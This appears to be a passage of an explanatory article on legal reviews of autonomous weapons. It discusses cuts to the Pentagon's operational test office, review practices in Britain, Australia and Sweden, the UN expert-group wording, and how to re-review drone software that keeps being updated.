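A lawyer can't repeat a trial and may not know enough engineering to notice what it left out. In the United States, the most useful outside reviewer of trials has been DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office. For example, it reported that American ranges had too few enemy jammers and radar emulators. A lawyer could use that finding to question a claim that a weapon resists jamming.

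In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46, made up of 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions, and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. The Pentagon then proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds in its fiscal 2027 budget request, according to Liang.

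The armed services run most operational tests, so the cuts don't necessarily reduce the number of trials. But they leave fewer people outside the services to examine the plans, watch the runs and report what went wrong. With half the staff, the office has to review fewer weapons or review each less closely. No public comparison shows whether the trials have become worse as a result, and this would be hard to establish because the reports don't include flaws that nobody looked for.

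The office's workload may grow at the same time. The directive already makes it responsible for standards for realistic testing and for collecting data after fielding. The Senate committee would require it to ensure that autonomous weapons work against adaptive enemies, and Kelly would add the public standards. The office can approve test plans only for major programmes and others it has designated for oversight. A cheap drone may fall outside that group even if the army buys 10,000. The army must still test the drone, but the people who want it may be the only ones who judge the result.

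### Britain, Australia and Sweden

Britain organises its reviews differently. Military lawyers at a defence ministry research centre advise at several points during procurement. The ministry described the process publicly in 2016 but doesn't publish individual reviews. Early advice is valuable because designers can still change the weapon cheaply, though the lawyers work for the ministry that is buying it.

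Australia explained its legal review procedure to the UN expert group in 2018, and a year later described a wider "system of control" for autonomous weapons. The layers of that system include legal review, design, testing, training, limits on use and evaluation after operations. This approach suits autonomous weapons because a trial result may be acceptable with trained operators and a narrow target list but not without them. However, staff responsible for one layer may assume that those responsible for another have dealt with a problem.

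Sweden has reviewed weapons through a separate delegation since the 1970s. Its members include lawyers, military officers, doctors and weapons engineers, and they can urge the authority that submits a weapon to redesign it, look for an alternative or restrict its use. An engineer on the delegation could ask why all the tractors in a trial were the same colour, which a lawyer working alone might not think to ask.

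Their procedures show who reads the evidence, but none of the three appears to have published a minimum number of trials for an autonomous weapon, an acceptable rate of mistaken engagements or a rule for when an update needs a new review.

### The UN talks

The UN expert group hasn't filled this gap. In 2019, participating states endorsed guiding principles that repeated the duty to review new weapons and called for risk assessment during design, testing and deployment. Human Rights Watch reported that the 2026 text dropped the references to predictability and reliability that the Red Cross had wanted to keep.

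The words "reliable" and "predictable" would have given lawyers specific evidence to ask for. A reliable weapon seldom fails, so evidence of reliability includes an error rate. Evidence of predictability includes the conditions in which the weapon will fail, because its users need to know how it will behave. A drone that always mistakes tractors for tanks is predictable but unreliable, and a commander can keep it away from farms. A drone that errs less often but at random is more reliable, but there is no obvious place where a commander could forbid its use to prevent those errors.

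States that have joined the protocol must still conduct reviews, and a government can demand both properties under its own rules. But the group works by consensus, which favours wording that every government can accept. Even a requirement for "realistic" tests would resolve little unless someone outside the testing state could compare the test with the intended use.

### Are the reviews worth much?

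Critics say, largely correctly, that a review has every weakness of the trials behind it. If every role-player walked upright, or the simulation had no smoke, the lawyer's opinion has the same gap, and a signature may make the evidence look stronger than it is. A lawyer can reduce the problem by treating anything untested as unknown. In the example above, the trials included no surrendering crews, which is a reason to withhold approval. A careless reader might instead be reassured that the trials recorded no mistakes with surrendering crews.

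An army that plans to fight a competent enemy among civilians should expect decoys, jamming and people hiding behind farm carts, so these are part of a weapon's normal use. A trial that leaves them out hasn't tested the weapon's stated use, even if it followed the test plan exactly. The usual defence of such omissions is that a review concerns normal, expected use and needn't cover every strange event in a war. This justifies leaving out genuine misuse, such as a commander sending an anti-ship weapon into a city, but it is a weak reason to leave out conditions the army should expect.

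Governments have good reason to keep some test results secret, such as the angle from which a weapon mistakes a tractor for a tank, because an enemy could exploit them. That reason doesn't apply to the number of weapons reviews a government completes each year, how many led to a refusal or a restriction, or whether anyone independent saw the test data. Without this information, outsiders can't distinguish a demanding process from one that approves everything. A government could also let inspectors with security clearance read the full reports.

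Critics object that legal reviews suit weapons that don't change. A rifle approved in 1990 fires in much the same way today, but a drone's recognition software may change every month. Defenders reply that a lawyer can attach conditions to an approval and review the weapon again. Article 36 doesn't prevent this, and a substantially changed weapon arguably counts as a new one. But re-review works only if somebody notices the change and has the time and data to act on it.

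### Reviewing a weapon that keeps changing

Some lawyers and governments favour continuing review, in which approval lasts only while certain facts hold. A full review after every update would be impractical. If engineers release a new version every two weeks and a review takes three months, they will release about six new versions during each review.

A better scheme would set out in advance how much review each kind of change needs. An update to the operator's map colours might need only a note from the engineers. A retrained recogniser would go through a stored set of scenarios and some new live runs, and a lawyer would look at any kind of object that the new version attacks more often. A new type of target or a new theatre would require a full review. American medical regulators already allow something similar for devices that use AI. The manufacturer can obtain approval for a plan of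 future changes, including how it will test them, but needs a new application for changes outside the plan.

Small changes can add up. Suppose each update raises the rate of mistaken engagements by a tenth, which nobody considers substantial. Starting from 2 per cent, the rate after ten updates is:

2% × 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 5.2%

Testers who compare each version only with the one before may miss changes that build up over several versions. They should also compare each version with the one that the lawyers approved, which is the baseline in the American directive's test for whether a system needs new senior approval.

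Events in the field should also trigger a review, such as a mistaken engagement, a near miss, a new enemy decoy, or a rise in the number of attacks that the weapon's run-time checks block. The incident repository in the Senate committee's bill would help if the lawyers receive its contents and investigators look for civilian harm. Just Security points out that few of the Senate proposals specifically require anyone to report such harm, so a database could record many software crashes but omit the deaths of people whom the software confidently misclassified.

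If approval is always provisional, officials may accept weak evidence at first because they can correct mistakes later, a risk that supporters of continuing review sometimes overlook. A better second review can't compensate people harmed in the meantime. The first approval should therefore meet the full standard for the places and targets it covers, and later reviews should widen those limits only when new trials support it.

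### Lawyers on the test range

Lawyers could prevent some of these problems by working with the testers before the trial. In the drone example, the lawyer learned only from the final report that no crew had surrendered. Including 60 runs with surrendering crews in the original plan would have required some extra range time and a few more instructions to the role-players. To add them after the trial, the testers might have to book the range and gather the vehicles again, delaying the weapon by months, so there would be strong pressure to do without them.

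The lawyer would mainly help by turning legal duties into events that testers can stage. For example, the duty to spare those who surrender becomes a set of runs with different gestures, visibility and timing. Lawyers and engineers can also catch each other's mistakes. Engineers may not know that a medic is protected, or that a civilian bus can become a military target and then stop being one, while lawyers may not know that 300 runs at one site can provide less evidence than 30 independent runs.

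They should also agree before the trial what result would lead to a refusal, a restriction or more testing. Otherwise, a lawyer who sees 2 per cent in the report may find reasons to accept it, and might have found equally good reasons to accept 4 per cent. Setting the threshold first prevents the lawyer from choosing it to fit the weapon's score, although the threshold could still be wrong.

A lawyer who spends a year helping to design a weapon's trials may become attached to the weapon and be reluctant to say that the trials were inadequate. The simplest remedy is to have one lawyer help design the tests and another, who reports to a different superior, write the review. A small country without two suitably trained lawyers could borrow one from an ally that isn't buying the weapon. The reviewing lawyer should receive the raw results and the list of cancelled or excluded runs as well as the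 summary, because a trial with 300 reported encounters may have begun with 340.
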